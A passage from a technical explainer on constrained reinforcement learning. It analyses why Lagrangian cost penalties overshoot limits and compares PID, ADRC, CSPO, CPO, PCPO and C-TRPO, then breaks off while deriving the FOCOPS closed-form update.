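The training curves suggest a reason for the higher returns. With the fixed multiplier, cost is fully penalised from the first step, and the agent improves slowly and cautiously. The learned multiplier barely penalises cost at the start, so the agent first learns to earn reward and only later returns towards the limit. That order may help most on hard tasks, where a penalty from the outset could keep the agent from ever finding the reward. But the push runs had not fully converged, so part of the advantage there may only be faster learning.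 The drawback is that the agent tends to exceed the limit early in training.

### Why cost overshoots the limit

Apart from the clipping at zero, the multiplier after k updates equals its starting value plus η times the sum of the excesses (cost minus limit). It therefore keeps growing while the cost is above the limit, even if the cost has already begun to fall.

A toy model illustrates this. Suppose the limit is 25 and each policy update changes the cost per episode by 10(1 − ν). At ν = 0 the cost is not penalised, so pursuing reward raises it by 10 per update. At ν = 1 the effects of the reward and the penalty balance, so the cost stays constant, and at ν = 2 it falls by 10 per update. The multiplier follows the usual rule with η = 0.02, and training starts with the cost at the limit and ν = 0.

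| Update | Cost per episode | ν after the update | Stage of the cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.0 | 0.0 | Cost is free and starts to climb |
| 2 | 35.0 | 0.2 | Over the limit, but the penalty is still too weak |
| 4 | 47.4 | 1.0 | Cost peaks as ν reaches the right value |
| 6 | 42.8 | 1.8 | Cost is falling, but ν is still rising |
| 7 | 34.7 | 2.0 | ν peaks at twice the right value |
| 8 | 24.6 | 2.0 | Cost is back at the limit and falling fast |
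| 11 | 2.5 | 1.0 | Cost bottoms out, far below what the limit allows |
| 14 | 15.6 | 0.0 | The penalty has vanished |
| 15 | 25.6 | 0.0 | The cycle starts again |

At the fourth update ν has the right value, but the cost is almost twice the limit, so the rule raises ν further. By the time the cost is acceptable again, the penalty is far too strong, and the agent gives up reward to become much safer than necessary. The cost averages almost exactly 25 over the 14-update cycle, although it is above the limit for six of those updates.

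ν peaks about a quarter of a cycle after the cost does. This 90-degree lag is typical of integral controllers, which set their output according to the accumulated error. Stooke and colleagues recognised that the multiplier rule is such a controller. They saw the lag when they trained Doggo, a simulated four-legged robot with 12 joints, to press buttons without touching hazards. In most of the Safety Gym tasks they tried, the cost oscillated or overshot the limit and was slow to settle.

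The mathematics is that of a spring. Stooke and colleagues build on an analysis by Platt and Barr from 1988, which is easiest to follow with a single parameter x, an objective f(x) to minimise and a constraint g(x) = 0. Let x follow the gradient of the Lagrangian, let ν accumulate the violation at rate α, and write dots for rates of change during training:

ẋ = −f′(x) − νg′(x),  ν̇ = αg(x).

Differentiating the first equation and inserting the second gives

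ẍ + (f″ + νg″)ẋ + αg g′ = 0.

The last term pulls x back towards the constraint like a spring, and the middle term acts as friction. The friction comes only from the curvature of f and g, so if both are straight lines, x oscillates forever, as in the toy model. With enough curvature, updating the multiplier slowly (a small α) removes the oscillation, consistent with the theory's requirement for separate time scales, but x then takes a long time to return to the limit.

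In the toy model, raising the multiplier's step size η fourfold roughly halves both the height of the overshoot and the length of the cycle. Stooke and colleagues saw the same trend when Doggo had to reach goals under a cost limit of 50. As the step size increased, the oscillations became shorter and smaller and finally disappeared. But returns also fell. A fast multiplier responds to the noise in every batch of episodes, and in their runs the penalty jumped between its extremes, which left the agent little time under a steady penalty to learn about reward.

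*How Does the Lagrangian Guide Safe Reinforcement Learning through Diffusion Models?* offers an explanation other than lag, attributing the instability of primal-dual methods to the non-convexity of the Lagrangian. Non-convexity may well worsen the instability for neural networks, but it cannot be the whole cause, because the toy model uses only linear functions and still oscillates.

### Proportional and derivative terms

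Control engineers have a standard cure for a sluggish integral controller, the proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controller, and Stooke and colleagues applied it to the multiplier. After each batch, their rule computes

Δ = J_C − b,
I ← max(0, I + Δ),
D = max(0, J_C − previous J_C),
ν = max(0, K_P Δ + K_I I + K_D D).

The designer chooses the three gains K_P, K_I and K_D. Setting K_P = K_D = 0 leaves only the running total I and gives the ordinary rule with η = K_I.

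The proportional term K_P Δ depends only on the current excess, so it shrinks as soon as the cost falls. In the spring equation, it adds friction proportional to (g′)², which is never negative. Adding K_P = 0.05 to the toy model, with K_I still at 0.02, lowers the peak cost from 47 to 38 and keeps the cost within 1 of the limit from the eighth update onwards. The integral term is still necessary because Δ is zero once the cost has settled at the limit, and only the accumulated total can then hold ν at the value that keeps the cost there.

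The derivative term can raise the multiplier before the cost limit is violated. If cost jumps from 10 to 20 under a limit of 25, the excess is −5 and D is 10. With K_P = K_D = 0.05 and a running total of zero, ν becomes −0.25 + 0.5 = 0.25, so the agent is penalised for cost while still within the limit. D is zero when cost falls, so this term never slows a return to safety.

Stooke and colleagues tested the rule with PPO on four Safety Gym tasks, averaging four runs per setting. They scored each setting by its total hard violation over all training iterations. Adding a proportional term with K_P of 0.25 or 1 lowered this total in all four tasks for any K_I below 0.1. In the Doggo task with a limit of 50, the proportional term also gave combinations of high return and low violation that no setting of the plain rule reached. Derivative control removed the remaining overshoot in the button task.

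Later tests were less favourable to PID control. *Saute RL (2022)*, which introduced a rival method, found no significant difference between PID control and TRPO-L even after considerable tuning. On a task where a simulated car had to reach goals, both methods had a mean task score of 2.91 during training. PID control had a lower mean cost than TRPO-L, 13.7 against 16.7, but the worst 1% of its episodes had costs of at least 83, compared with at least 64 for TRPO-L.

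Spoor and colleagues compared the ordinary gradient rule with a proportional-integral (PI) rule, leaving the derivative gain at zero. The table gives the highest return achieved while the cost was within the limit, and the share of training steps on which the cost exceeded the limit after first reaching it.

| Task | Best return, gradient | Over limit, gradient | Best return, PI | Over limit, PI |
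|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | 46.99 | 44.7% | 47.82 | 17.3% |
| Goal | 18.76 | 47.3% | limit never reached | – |
| Button | 5.23 | 24.4% | 4.17 | 26.6% |
| Push | 3.04 | 20.8% | 3.63 | 2.2% |

The multiplier moved more smoothly under PI control in all four tasks, but violations clearly fell in only two. Spoor and colleagues conclude that PID control is not a plug-and-play replacement, and that it shifts the stability problem to the choice of gains. Their own experiments illustrate this, as they tried one setting, K_P = K_I = 0.0001, while the gradient rule had a step size of 0.035. With a constant excess of 25, the integral term needs 400 updates to raise ν by 1. They had tested fixed multipliers as high as 7.5 on the goal task, so the PI rule may have been too slow to reach a sufficient penalty there. Its failure on that task is therefore weak evidence about how a well-tuned controller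 would perform, but it does show how a badly chosen gain can hurt results.

The gains need tuning partly because they depend on the scale of the rewards. If all rewards grow tenfold, every gain has to grow tenfold to produce the same training run. Stooke and colleagues proposed multiplying the cost gradient by the ratio of the reward gradient's length to the cost gradient's length, so that both have equal influence on the update at ν = 1. In a simple goal task with rewards scaled by 0.1, 1 and 10, this made the training curves nearly identical. The rescaling makes gains easier to transfer between tasks, but they still need tuning.

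### Disturbance rejection and a moving target

Fixed gains can also stop working well during training, because cost responds differently to the penalty as the policy improves. Active disturbance rejection control (ADRC), a control engineering method from the 1990s, handles changing systems by estimating everything the controller doesn't model as a single "disturbance" and cancelling it. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), by a different group from the FOCOPS team, applies ADRC to the multiplier.

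They treat the cost return as an object with a position J_C and a speed J̇_C. The penalty pushes it downwards and an unknown force f does the rest, so that J̈_C = f − ν. An auxiliary calculation called an observer tracks f from the measured costs, and a gain ω sets how quickly its estimate f̂ adapts. The method also replaces the fixed limit b by a moving target r(t), which starts at the agent's current cost and slides smoothly down (or up) to b. The multiplier is

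ν = k_p(J_C − r) + k_d(J̇_C − ṙ) + f̂ − r̈,

again with a floor at zero.

The speed of the target r depends on a constant c. If the cost is initially 65 and not changing, the limit is 25 and c = 0.1, then r is 65 at time 0, about 54 at time 10, 41 at time 20 and 27 at time 50. The penalty therefore builds up gradually instead of jumping at the start of training, when the gap between the cost and the limit is widest.

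Substituting the observer's formula for f̂ gives

ν = (k_p + ωk_d)(J_C − r) + (k_d + ω)(J̇_C − ṙ) + ωk_p ∫(J_C − r)dt − r̈.

This is a PID rule applied to the distance from the moving target. Raising ω strengthens the proportional, derivative and integral terms together. The method computes a lower bound for ω during training from how abruptly the cost changes, so the designer has one less choice to make. In an ablation on one task, in which a simulated racing car had to reach goals, the full method with PPO was over the limit 33% of the time. This rose to 65% without the moving target and 54% without the computed ω. Plain PID control was over the limit 79% of the time.

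According to the abstract, the method produces up to 74% fewer violations, up to 89% smaller violations and up to 67% lower average costs. All three figures match one comparison in a test of the method's sensitivity to its gains. With PPO on the racing-car task and k_p = 0.01, the agent was over the limit 20.4% of the time, compared with 79.3% for PID control. The average excess fell from 23.9 to 2.5 and the average cost from 46.4 to 15.4. But k_p = 0.01 was the best of three values tried, not the default of 0.1, while PID control ran with a single setting.

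The main comparison is a better guide. It covers two tasks and four underlying algorithms (PPO, TRPO, DDPG and TD3), with the limit set to 25 throughout. Unlike PPO and TRPO, DDPG and TD3 reuse data from older policies.

| Algorithm | Pushing a box: over limit, PID | Pushing a box: over limit, ADRC | Racing car: over limit, PID | Racing car: over limit, ADRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 62% | 42% | 72% | 47% |
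| TRPO | 45% | 29% | 49% | 34% |
| DDPG | 52% | 47% | 72% | 68% |
| TD3 | 70% | 41% | 73% | 71% |

ADRC has the lower figure in every row, but the reductions range from 3% to 42%. With PPO on the racing-car task, the reduction is 35%, and the standard deviations are above 20 percentage points for both methods. The average cost during training was below the limit in four of the eight cases with ADRC and in none with PID control. The improvement looks real, but typically about half the claimed figure or less.

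The claim that ADRC removes trial-and-error tuning is harder to accept, because the designer still has to choose k_p, k_d and c. In the sensitivity test with PPO, raising k_p from 0.01 to 1 increased the time over the limit from 20% to 70%, and varying c between 0.05 and 0.25 moved it between 33% and 63%. All of these settings beat the PID baseline on that task, which limits the harm from a poor choice, but the differences between them are large. Anyone reimplementing the method also has to decide which derivative gain to use, because the formula gives k_d + ω and the pseudocode gives k_p + ω.

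Zhang and colleagues also measured final performance on Swimmer, in which a simulated chain of links must swim forward. Compared with PID, ADRC cut the time over the limit from 28% to 14% with PPO and from 38% to 12% with TRPO. Average reward barely changed with PPO (30.1 for PID and 29.4 for ADRC) and rose from 28.7 to 36.3 with TRPO.

### Scaling the penalty to the slope of the constraint

PID and ADRC set one multiplier per batch of episodes, using only measured costs. Constraint-sensitive policy optimization (CSPO; Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon, 2026) also uses the gradient of the cost with respect to the network's parameters. It starts from the geometric problem of finding the smallest parameter change that brings the cost back to the limit.

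Let g(θ) be the estimated excess cost of a policy with parameters θ. Close to the current parameters, a change Δθ alters g by about ∇g · Δθ. The shortest change that brings g to zero under this approximation is

Δθ = −g ∇g / ‖∇g‖²,

where ‖∇g‖ is the length of the gradient. Where the cost responds strongly to the parameters, a short step is enough, and where it barely responds, the step has to be long. Correcting the whole excess at once would be risky with noisy estimates, so CSPO aims for a fraction α of it. To this end it adds the penalty (α/2)w[g]₊² to the objective, where [g]₊ is the excess if there is one and zero otherwise, and w is 1/‖∇g‖² with a small constant in the denominator to prevent division by zero.

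In the policy gradient, the cost term then has the effective multiplier

ν + αw[g]₊.

With an excess of 10 and α = 0.5, a gradient of length 20 gives w = 1/400 and raises the multiplier ν by only 0.0125, while a gradient of length 2 gives w = 1/4 and raises it by 1.25. In both cases, the extra term would lower the cost by about 5 in a gradient step of size 1. A fixed proportional gain would add the same amount to ν in both places, so the correction would be too large where the cost is steep or too small where it is flat.

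The extra term acts as a one-sided proportional controller whose gain is set automatically. It corrects violations immediately, while ν follows the ordinary update rule and makes the long-term adjustment. PPO takes many small gradient steps on each batch, and CSPO re-estimates g at every step, so the correction weakens as the policy approaches the limit instead of staying constant until the next batch. The term vanishes once the policy is feasible, so the original and modified problems have the same solutions to the first-order optimality conditions.

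Belouadah and colleagues report that CSPO returned to the limit faster than earlier primal-dual and penalty methods on navigation and locomotion tasks, while keeping more of its reward. They also measure how often a policy exceeds the limit during training, how long it takes to recover and how much reward it keeps meanwhile. These measures suit the problem better than a final average, which can miss a cycle like the one in the toy model.

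In CSPO, the designer chooses α between 0 and 1. The algorithm clips w and smooths it over time, because a nearly flat constraint would otherwise produce a very large penalty. Stooke and colleagues noted in 2020 that quadratic penalties add damping, much as their own proportional term does, but also add a curvature term that can counteract it. CSPO's penalty is quadratic, so its damping is not guaranteed far from the limit, where the linear approximation is poor.

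A more radical way to avoid the lag is to stop accumulating violations altogether. Yu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, compute a fresh multiplier from each batch. Simply choosing the ν that minimises the Lagrangian for the current policy would not work, because the answer jumps from zero to the largest allowed value as soon as the cost passes the limit. They smooth this response. Between zero and the cap, their multiplier satisfies

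ν = β(J_C + m(ν) − b),

where m(ν) is the average cost of the episodes with extra weight on those that have a high return after the cost penalty, and β is a constant. Since m is added to J_C, the penalty can start while the average cost is still below the limit.

Without a running total, however, the cost may not settle at b. Suppose that m equals J_C, the limit b is 25 and the optimal multiplier is 1. With β = 0.04 the cost settles at 25. With β = 0.08 it settles at 18.75, leaving part of the allowance unused, and with β = 0.02 it settles at 37.5, well over the limit. Yu and colleagues prove that their method finds the constrained optimum when β matches the optimal multiplier, but a designer doesn't know that multiplier in advance. On HASARD, a set of tasks in which the agent sees only first-person camera images, the PPO version of their method stayed within the cost limit and earned a higher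 average reward than a human baseline in six of 18 settings.

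## Constrained policy updates inside a trust region

Primal-dual methods increase the penalty on cost only after a violation. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, instead recalculated the penalty from scratch at every update. Their algorithm, CPO, predicts the cost of policies close to the current one and picks the best one whose predicted cost is within the limit. They presented it as the first general-purpose policy search method with guarantees of near-constraint satisfaction at every iteration. FOCOPS starts from the same update problem but solves it differently.

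### Predicting the cost of a new policy

The prediction rests on an identity that Sham Kakade and John Langford published in 2002, now usually called the performance difference lemma. For an old policy π and a new policy π′,

J_C(π′) − J_C(π) = 1/(1 − γ) × E[ A_C(s, a) ].

Here A_C is the cost advantage under the old policy, and the states and actions come from the new policy. The same identity holds for reward.

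The cost advantage of an action is the expected value of C(s, a) + γV_C(s′) − V_C(s). The proof sums these terms along an episode of the new policy, with weight γᵗ on step t. Each γV_C(s′) cancels the −V_C(s) of the next step, which leaves the episode's discounted cost minus V_C(s₀). Both policies start from the same distribution, so the average of this difference is J_C(π′) − J_C(π). The factor 1/(1 − γ) converts a discount-weighted average over time steps into a discounted sum.

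In the fast/slow example, suppose the agent goes fast 40% of the time, at an average cost of 0.8 per step. The cost advantage is 1.2 for fast and −0.8 for slow. A new policy that goes fast half the time has an expected cost advantage of 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 per step. Dividing by 1 − γ = 0.01 gives 20, which matches the rise in cost return from 80 to 100.

With more than one state, the identity requires the states that the new policy will visit, which nobody knows before running it. CPO therefore uses the states that the old policy visited. The resulting estimate, called a surrogate, is

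J_C(π) + 1/(1 − γ) × E[ A_C(s, a) ], with s from π and a from π′.

The algorithm can compute a surrogate for the true return from existing data by weighting each recorded action by the ratio of its probability under the new policy to its probability under the old one. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026), which builds on CPO, relies on this surrogate having the same value and gradient as the true return at the current policy, which makes it accurate for small policy changes.

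The earlier two-state robot shows how the error grows. Suppose that going forward twice now incurs a cost of 1 instead of earning a reward. Again ignoring discounting, a policy that goes forward with probability p in each state has an expected cost of p². If the probability changes to p′, the surrogate is p² + 2p(p′ − p), which is too low by exactly (p′ − p)². When the probability rises from 0.1 to 0.2, the surrogate predicts a cost of 0.03, and the true cost is 0.04. When it rises from 0.1 to 0.5, the prediction is 0.09, and the true cost is 0.25. The surrogate is too low because the new policy reaches the second state more often, while the surrogate still weights that state by its old frequency.

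### The update problem

CPO combines the surrogate with the trust region familiar from TRPO. Given the current policy π_k, the next policy is the solution π of this problem:

maximise E[ A(s, a) ]

subject to J_C(π_k) + 1/(1 − γ) × E[ A_C(s, a) ] ≤ b

and average D_KL(π ‖ π_k) ≤ δ.

All the averages are taken over states visited by π_k, with actions drawn from the candidate π. The objective leaves out J(π_k) and the factor 1/(1 − γ), since neither affects which candidate is best. The cost constraint must include the expected cost of π_k and the factor 1/(1 − γ), because both affect whether a candidate stays within the fixed limit b. With several costs, each has its own constraint.

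Suppose the agent in the example goes fast 45% of the time, which gives a cost return of 90 against a limit of 100. With δ = 0.02, the trust region alone would allow an update to raise this to about 55%. The cost constraint stops the increase at 50%, and further updates leave it there.

### What the worst-case bound is worth

Achiam and colleagues bound how far the true cost of the new policy can exceed the limit when the surrogate is within it. Let ε be the largest expected cost advantage of the new policy in any state, in absolute value. The argument has three steps:

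1. The surrogate averages the new policy's expected cost advantage over the old states, while the true cost uses the new ones. Its error is at most ε/(1 − γ) times the sum of the absolute differences between the two visitation distributions.
2. This sum is at most 2γ/(1 − γ) times the average total variation distance between the policies, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in their action probabilities. The second factor of 1/(1 − γ) appears because one changed action can alter every later state.
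3. By Pinsker's inequality, the total variation distance is at most the square root of half the KL divergence. Its average is therefore at most √(δ/2).

Multiplying these together gives

J_C(π_{k+1}) ≤ b + √(2δ) γε / (1 − γ)².

With δ = 0.02 and γ = 0.99, the permitted excess is 0.2 × 0.99 × 10,000 = 1980 times ε. An ε of 0.01 therefore allows an excess of about 20, which is large compared with the cost limit of 25 that many experiments use. In the fast/slow example, a move from 40% to 50% fast has a divergence of about 0.02 and an ε of 0.2. The bound allows the cost return to exceed the limit by 396, but the actual excess is zero. No policy in the example can have a cost return above 200.

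The bound is looser still in the original experiments, which used γ = 0.995 and δ = 0.01. These values allow an excess of up to about 5,600ε, while the cost limits were between 0.1 and 10. To guarantee an excess below 10, ε must be below 0.0018. Nobody can check this condition in a robot simulator, because ε is a maximum over all states, including those that never appear in the data.

So the bound cannot certify that a trained policy is safe. It is more useful as a reason to combine the surrogate with a trust region, since the excess vanishes as δ goes to zero. The bound measures this excess from b instead of from the previous policy's cost, so errors do not accumulate across updates, provided that each update problem has a solution and the algorithm finds it. A bound of the same form limits how much return an update can lose when the current policy satisfies the cost constraint.

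The formula is probably far too pessimistic for typical small updates. The worst case requires the extra visits to fall on exactly the states where the cost advantage is largest. Also, ε shrinks when the policy changes little, because a policy's expected advantage over itself is zero.

Achiam and colleagues also derived an update that would never break the limit. It adds the error bound to the surrogate, as a penalty on the divergence, and requires the total to stay below b. If the current policy is feasible, this problem always has a solution. But for discount factors near 1, the penalty is so large that each update would change the policy very little. They used a trust region instead, which allows larger updates but doesn't strictly guarantee that the policy stays within the limit.

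### How CPO computes an update

Even the relaxed problem is too hard to solve directly for a neural network. CPO replaces it with an approximation in the parameter change x = θ − θ_k. Let g be the gradient of the reward objective, g_C the gradient of the cost surrogate, H the Fisher information matrix and c = J_C(π_k) − b the current excess cost. The approximate problem is to

maximise g · x subject to c + g_C · x ≤ 0 and ½ xᵀHx ≤ δ.

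The objective and the cost are now linear, and the KL limit is an ellipsoid. With a multiplier ν on the cost constraint and a multiplier λ on the KL limit, the solution has the form

x = (1/λ) H⁻¹(g − νg_C).

This is a natural gradient step on reward minus ν times cost, as in a Lagrangian method, but ν comes from the current problem and carries no memory of past violations. The dual problem has only one unknown per constraint, plus λ, however large the network is. With a single cost it has an explicit solution in terms of three numbers:

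q = gᵀH⁻¹g, r = gᵀH⁻¹g_C and s = g_CᵀH⁻¹g_C.

If both limits bind, then

λ = √( (q − r²/s) / (2δ − c²/s) ) and ν = (r + λc)/s.

The number r measures how much the direction that improves reward also raises cost. When the policy is at the limit, c = 0 and ν = r/s. This value removes only the part of the reward step that would raise the cost. The value of ν is higher when the cost is above the limit and lower when it is below.

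If a policy has two parameters, with g = (1, 1), g_C = (0, 1), H equal to the identity matrix and δ = 0.5, a step can have length at most 1. TRPO would take the step (0.71, 0.71), which raises the predicted cost by 0.71. If the current policy's cost is at the limit, CPO gets ν = 1 and takes the step (1, 0), which improves the reward objective by 1 without changing the predicted cost.

The full procedure for one update is as follows:

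1. Run the current policy and estimate g, g_C, c and the products of H with vectors.
2. Find H⁻¹g and H⁻¹g_C by conjugate gradients. The network for the four-legged "ant" robot in the original experiments had about 4,500 parameters, so H would have some 20 million entries.
3. Check whether the trust region and the cost constraint overlap. By the linear estimate, one update can lower the cost by at most √(2δs). If the excess is larger than that, the problem has no solution.
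4. If they overlap, solve the dual and propose the step x. Otherwise, propose a recovery step −√(2δ/s) H⁻¹g_C, which reduces cost as fast as possible and ignores reward.
5. Search backwards along the proposed step, shortening it until the sampled estimates satisfy the limits.

Zhang and colleagues attribute CPO's errors to sampling, Taylor expansion and conjugate gradients, and they designed FOCOPS to avoid some of CPO's computations. CPO's surrogate, line search and recovery step also have weaknesses.

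| Stage | Source of error or waste |
|---|---|
| Sampling | A finite batch gives noisy estimates of cost and advantages, and the value networks add bias |
| Surrogate | The old policy's states stand in for those of the new policy |
| Taylor expansion | Straight lines and an ellipsoid fit the real functions only for small steps |
| Conjugate gradients | The iterative method only approximates H⁻¹g and H⁻¹g_C |
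| Line search | A heavily shortened step makes little use of the data behind it |
| Recovery | The agent may lose return while it brings the cost down |

The line search evaluates the surrogate and the divergence directly, so it can detect a step for which the linear or quadratic approximation was poor. However, it uses the same batch, so it cannot detect errors in the data or in the surrogate. When the cost limit binds, CPO aims for a predicted cost of exactly b, so symmetric estimation errors alone would put about half of its policies over the limit.

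Achiam and colleagues ran into the estimation problem in their experiments. For the more complex robots, they had to give less weight to measured costs further in the future when estimating cost advantages. Without this change, the estimated cost gradient was much too large and the algorithm took unsafe steps.

"Constrained Policy Optimization" also adds a safety margin called cost shaping. A separate network predicts the probability that the agent will enter an unsafe state within the next few steps, and the algorithm adds this probability to the cost. The agent then incurs some cost before anything goes wrong, which also gives the learner a smoother signal than an occasional penalty of 1. In the paper's simulations, CPO kept this tightened cost close to the limit, while a primal-dual method often overshot or undershot it. In a separate test on the true cost, cost shaping made up for almost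 all of CPO's approximation errors, though CPO nearly met the limit without it.

Milosevic, Müller and Scherf (2024), in *Embedding Safety into RL*, report that in practice CPO tends to oscillate around the limit and overshoot it by a wide margin. They attribute this to noisy cost advantages and to the fact that the constraint affects the update only when the policy is already close to the limit. Computing a fresh multiplier removes the lag of the primal-dual rule, but the policy still tends to approach the constraint boundary without slowing down, even though the boundary's position is uncertain.

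### PCPO: improve first, then project

CPO's recovery step ignores reward, which Yang, Narasimhan and colleagues (2020), in *Projection-Based Constrained Policy Optimization*, considered a cause of slow learning. Each update of their algorithm, PCPO, starts with an ordinary TRPO step that ignores cost. If the resulting policy breaks the surrogate cost constraint, PCPO then projects it onto the closest policy that satisfies the constraint. Because the cost constraint is approximated linearly, there is almost always a policy to project onto, so PCPO needs no separate recovery mode.

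After the same approximations as in CPO, the update is

x = x_R − max(0, (g_C · x_R + c) / (g_CᵀL⁻¹g_C)) L⁻¹g_C,

where x_R = √(2δ/q) H⁻¹g is the TRPO step. The matrix L determines what "closest" means. Setting L = H measures distance by KL divergence, and setting L to the identity matrix measures it by ordinary distance between parameters. Yang and colleagues found that reward improved more steadily with the KL version, while the other version kept closer to the constraint but had more fluctuating rewards. Anyone implementing PCPO should include the factor 1/(1 − γ) in the cost surrogate. The problem statement in the original paper omits it, but the proof in its supplement and the restatement in *Constrained Update Projection Approach to Safe Policy Optimization* (2022) both have it. With γ = 0.99, leaving it out would understate the predicted change in cost a hundredfold.

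In the two-parameter example, PCPO first steps to (0.71, 0.71) and then projects to (0.71, 0). It gains 0.71 in the reward objective, compared with 1 for CPO. PCPO gains less because it uses part of its trust region on a cost increase that the projection then undoes, while CPO optimises the step within both limits at once.

The comparison changes when the policy is far over the limit. With an excess of 2, CPO's recovery step is (0, −1), which removes only half the excess. PCPO moves to (0.71, −2), which removes all of it by the linear estimate. But this step is more than twice as long as the trust region allows, so the estimate is less reliable.

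The worst-case bounds reflect this trade-off. For a feasible starting policy, PCPO with the KL projection has the same bound as CPO, because projection onto a convex set that contains the old policy does not move the new policy further from the old one. The proof assumes such a set and treats the KL divergence as symmetric, which is reasonable only for small steps. For an infeasible starting policy, the bound has δ + c²/(2s) in place of δ. In the example this is 2.5 instead of 0.5, which makes the bound about 2.2 times as large for the same ε.

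Yang and colleagues reported that PCPO had fewer constraint violations and earned more reward than CPO on their tasks, but Zhang and colleagues judged that it did not consistently outperform CPO.

### C-TRPO: a trust region of safe policies

CPO and PCPO let the policy move freely until it meets the constraint. Milosevic and colleagues proposed slowing it down earlier with constrained trust region policy optimization (C-TRPO), which changes the measure of distance between policies so that a step towards the cost limit counts as longer than an equal step away from it.

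Let m = b − J_C(π_k) be the current margin and z the predicted rise in cost. C-TRPO adds a barrier term B to the KL divergence and requires

average D_KL(π ‖ π_k) + βB ≤ δ.

In the version they tested,

B = z − (m − z) log( m/(m − z) ),

and B is infinite if z exceeds m. For small changes B is about z²/(2m), so the same rise in cost takes up more of δ when the margin is thin. A step that leaves the cost unchanged has B = 0 and can be as long as in TRPO. The path of the policy therefore bends to run alongside the constraint surface instead of heading straight into it.

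Suppose the agent in the fast/slow example goes fast 45% of the time, so its cost per step is 0.9 and its margin is 0.1. With δ = 0.02 and β = 1, one update moves C-TRPO to about 47.7% and CPO to 50%. The effect of β depends on the units of cost. If the same costs are expressed as discounted totals, m, z and B all become 100 times larger, and the step is much shorter.

As β goes to zero, the update approaches CPO's. A larger β makes the updates more conservative but, unlike a permanent penalty in the objective, does not change which policy is optimal. Milosevic and colleagues used β = 1 throughout and found that returns began to fall at higher values, partly because the barrier term is noisier than the KL divergence.

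The exact form of this update, started from a safe policy, provably never leaves the safe set. But it requires the true cost return of each candidate policy, which nobody can know before running that policy. The practical algorithm again uses the surrogate and noisy estimates, so it can still break the limit. Its worst-case bound has the same form as CPO's, with δ reduced by βB. A second theorem guarantees safety and convergence to the best feasible policy, assuming infinitesimal steps, exact gradients and a policy class that can represent every policy.

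When the practical algorithm leaves the safe set, it minimises cost with TRPO steps, as CPO does, but it returns to normal training only once the cost has fallen to a stricter level than the limit b. This level was 0.8b in the experiments, so with a limit of 25 the agent keeps reducing its cost to 20. The delay stops the policy from getting stuck at the boundary. On Safety Gymnasium, C-TRPO accumulated less violation during training than CPO. Separate tests of the barrier and the delayed return showed that both contributed.

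C-TRPO needs no more computation than CPO, but all three algorithms must apply the inverse of the Fisher matrix at every update. Belouadah and colleagues call this computation the main drawback of second-order trust-region methods and cite earlier studies in which simpler first-order methods did as well or better. FOCOPS keeps CPO's update problem but replaces the Taylor expansions and conjugate gradients with a closed-form solution and ordinary gradient descent.

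## FOCOPS, step one: the best allowed update in closed form

CPO solves each update approximately, in terms of the network's weights. Zhang and colleagues instead look for the best policy among all possible choices of action probabilities in each state, whether or not a network could reproduce them. This larger problem is easier to solve, and its solution, the optimal update policy π*, has an explicit formula with only two unknown numbers. FOCOPS then trains the network to imitate π*.

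Like CPO, FOCOPS still has errors from sampling and from using the old policy's states. The imitation step adds another error, because the network can only approximate π*.

### Why the problem becomes convex

Let π_k be the current policy, and let

b̃ = (1 − γ)(b − J_C(π_k))

be its margin to the cost limit, converted to a per-step figure. The update problem is then to

maximise E[ A(s, a) ]

subject to E[ A_C(s, a) ] ≤ b̃

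and average D_KL(π ‖ π_k) ≤ δ,

with states from π_k and actions from the candidate π. The unknowns are the probabilities π(a|s), one for each state and action.

- The objective is the sum of d(s)π(a|s)A(s, a) over all states and actions. The frequencies d and the advantages A belong to the old policy, so they are fixed numbers and the objective is linear in π.
- The cost constraint is linear for the same reason.
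- The divergence in one state is the sum of π log π minus the sum of π log π_k. The second sum is linear. Each term of the first has second derivative 1/π, which is positive, so the divergence is convex, and so is its average over states.

A linear objective with these constraints makes a convex problem, although the CMDP itself is generally not convex in the action probabilities. The problem becomes convex because the surrogate replaces the true cost with a linear approximation, which introduces some error. For the two-state robot that incurs a cost when it goes forward twice, the true cost p′² is curved in the new probability p′, but the surrogate p² + 2p(p′ − p) is a straight line.

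### Strong duality when the policy sits at the limit

The derivation of π* swaps a maximum and a minimum, which requires strong duality. Zhang and colleagues obtain strong duality from Slater's condition by assuming that the current policy π_k is feasible. Because π_k has zero divergence from itself, it satisfies the trust region constraint strictly. If its cost return is below b, then b̃ is positive and π_k also satisfies the cost constraint strictly.

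A policy exactly at the limit has b̃ = 0 and meets the cost constraint only with equality. The plain version of Slater's condition requires every inequality constraint to hold strictly, but Boyd and Vandenberghe note in *Convex Optimization* that linear inequalities are exempt. The cost constraint is linear, so the proof has no gap here. Lecture notes from the Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago explain that strict inequality leaves room to tighten the limits slightly without losing feasibility, and add that linear programmes have strong duality under much weaker assumptions.

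With a single cost, one can also find a strictly feasible policy directly. In every state, the cost advantage averages to zero over the old policy's actions, so unless all cost advantages are zero, some action in some visited state has a negative cost advantage. Shifting a little probability to that action lowers the predicted cost, and a small enough shift keeps the divergence below δ. If all cost advantages are zero, no candidate changes the predicted cost, and the constraint has no effect.

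Strong duality holds if the current policy π_k is feasible. It also holds if π_k exceeds the cost limit but some other policy strictly inside the trust region meets it. If no policy in the trust region meets the limit, the update problem has no solution, and the dual function falls without bound as ν grows.

### Deriving the formula

With a multiplier λ on the trust region and ν on the cost, the Lagrangian is

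L(π, λ, ν) = λδ + νb̃ + E[ A(s, a) − νA_C(s, a) ] − λ × average D_KL(π ‖ π_k).

By strong duality, one can first maximise L over π for fixed multipliers and then minimise the result over λ and ν. The terms λδ and νb̃ don't depend on π. The rest is a weighted sum over states, and each state's term involves only the action probabilities in that state. A problem with possibly infinitely many states thus splits into separate small ones. Leaving out s, each is to

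maximise the sum over a of π(a) [ A(a) − νA_C(a) − λ log( π(a)/π_k(a) ) ],

with the probabilities adding up to 1. A further multiplier ζ enforces this last condition. Setting the derivative with respect to π(a) to zero gives

A(a) − νA_C(a) − λ log( π(a)/π_k(a) ) − λ + ζ = 0,

where −λ comes from differentiating π log π. Solving for π(a) gives

π(a) = π_k(a) exp( (A(a) − νA_C(a))/λ ) exp( ζ/λ − 1 ).

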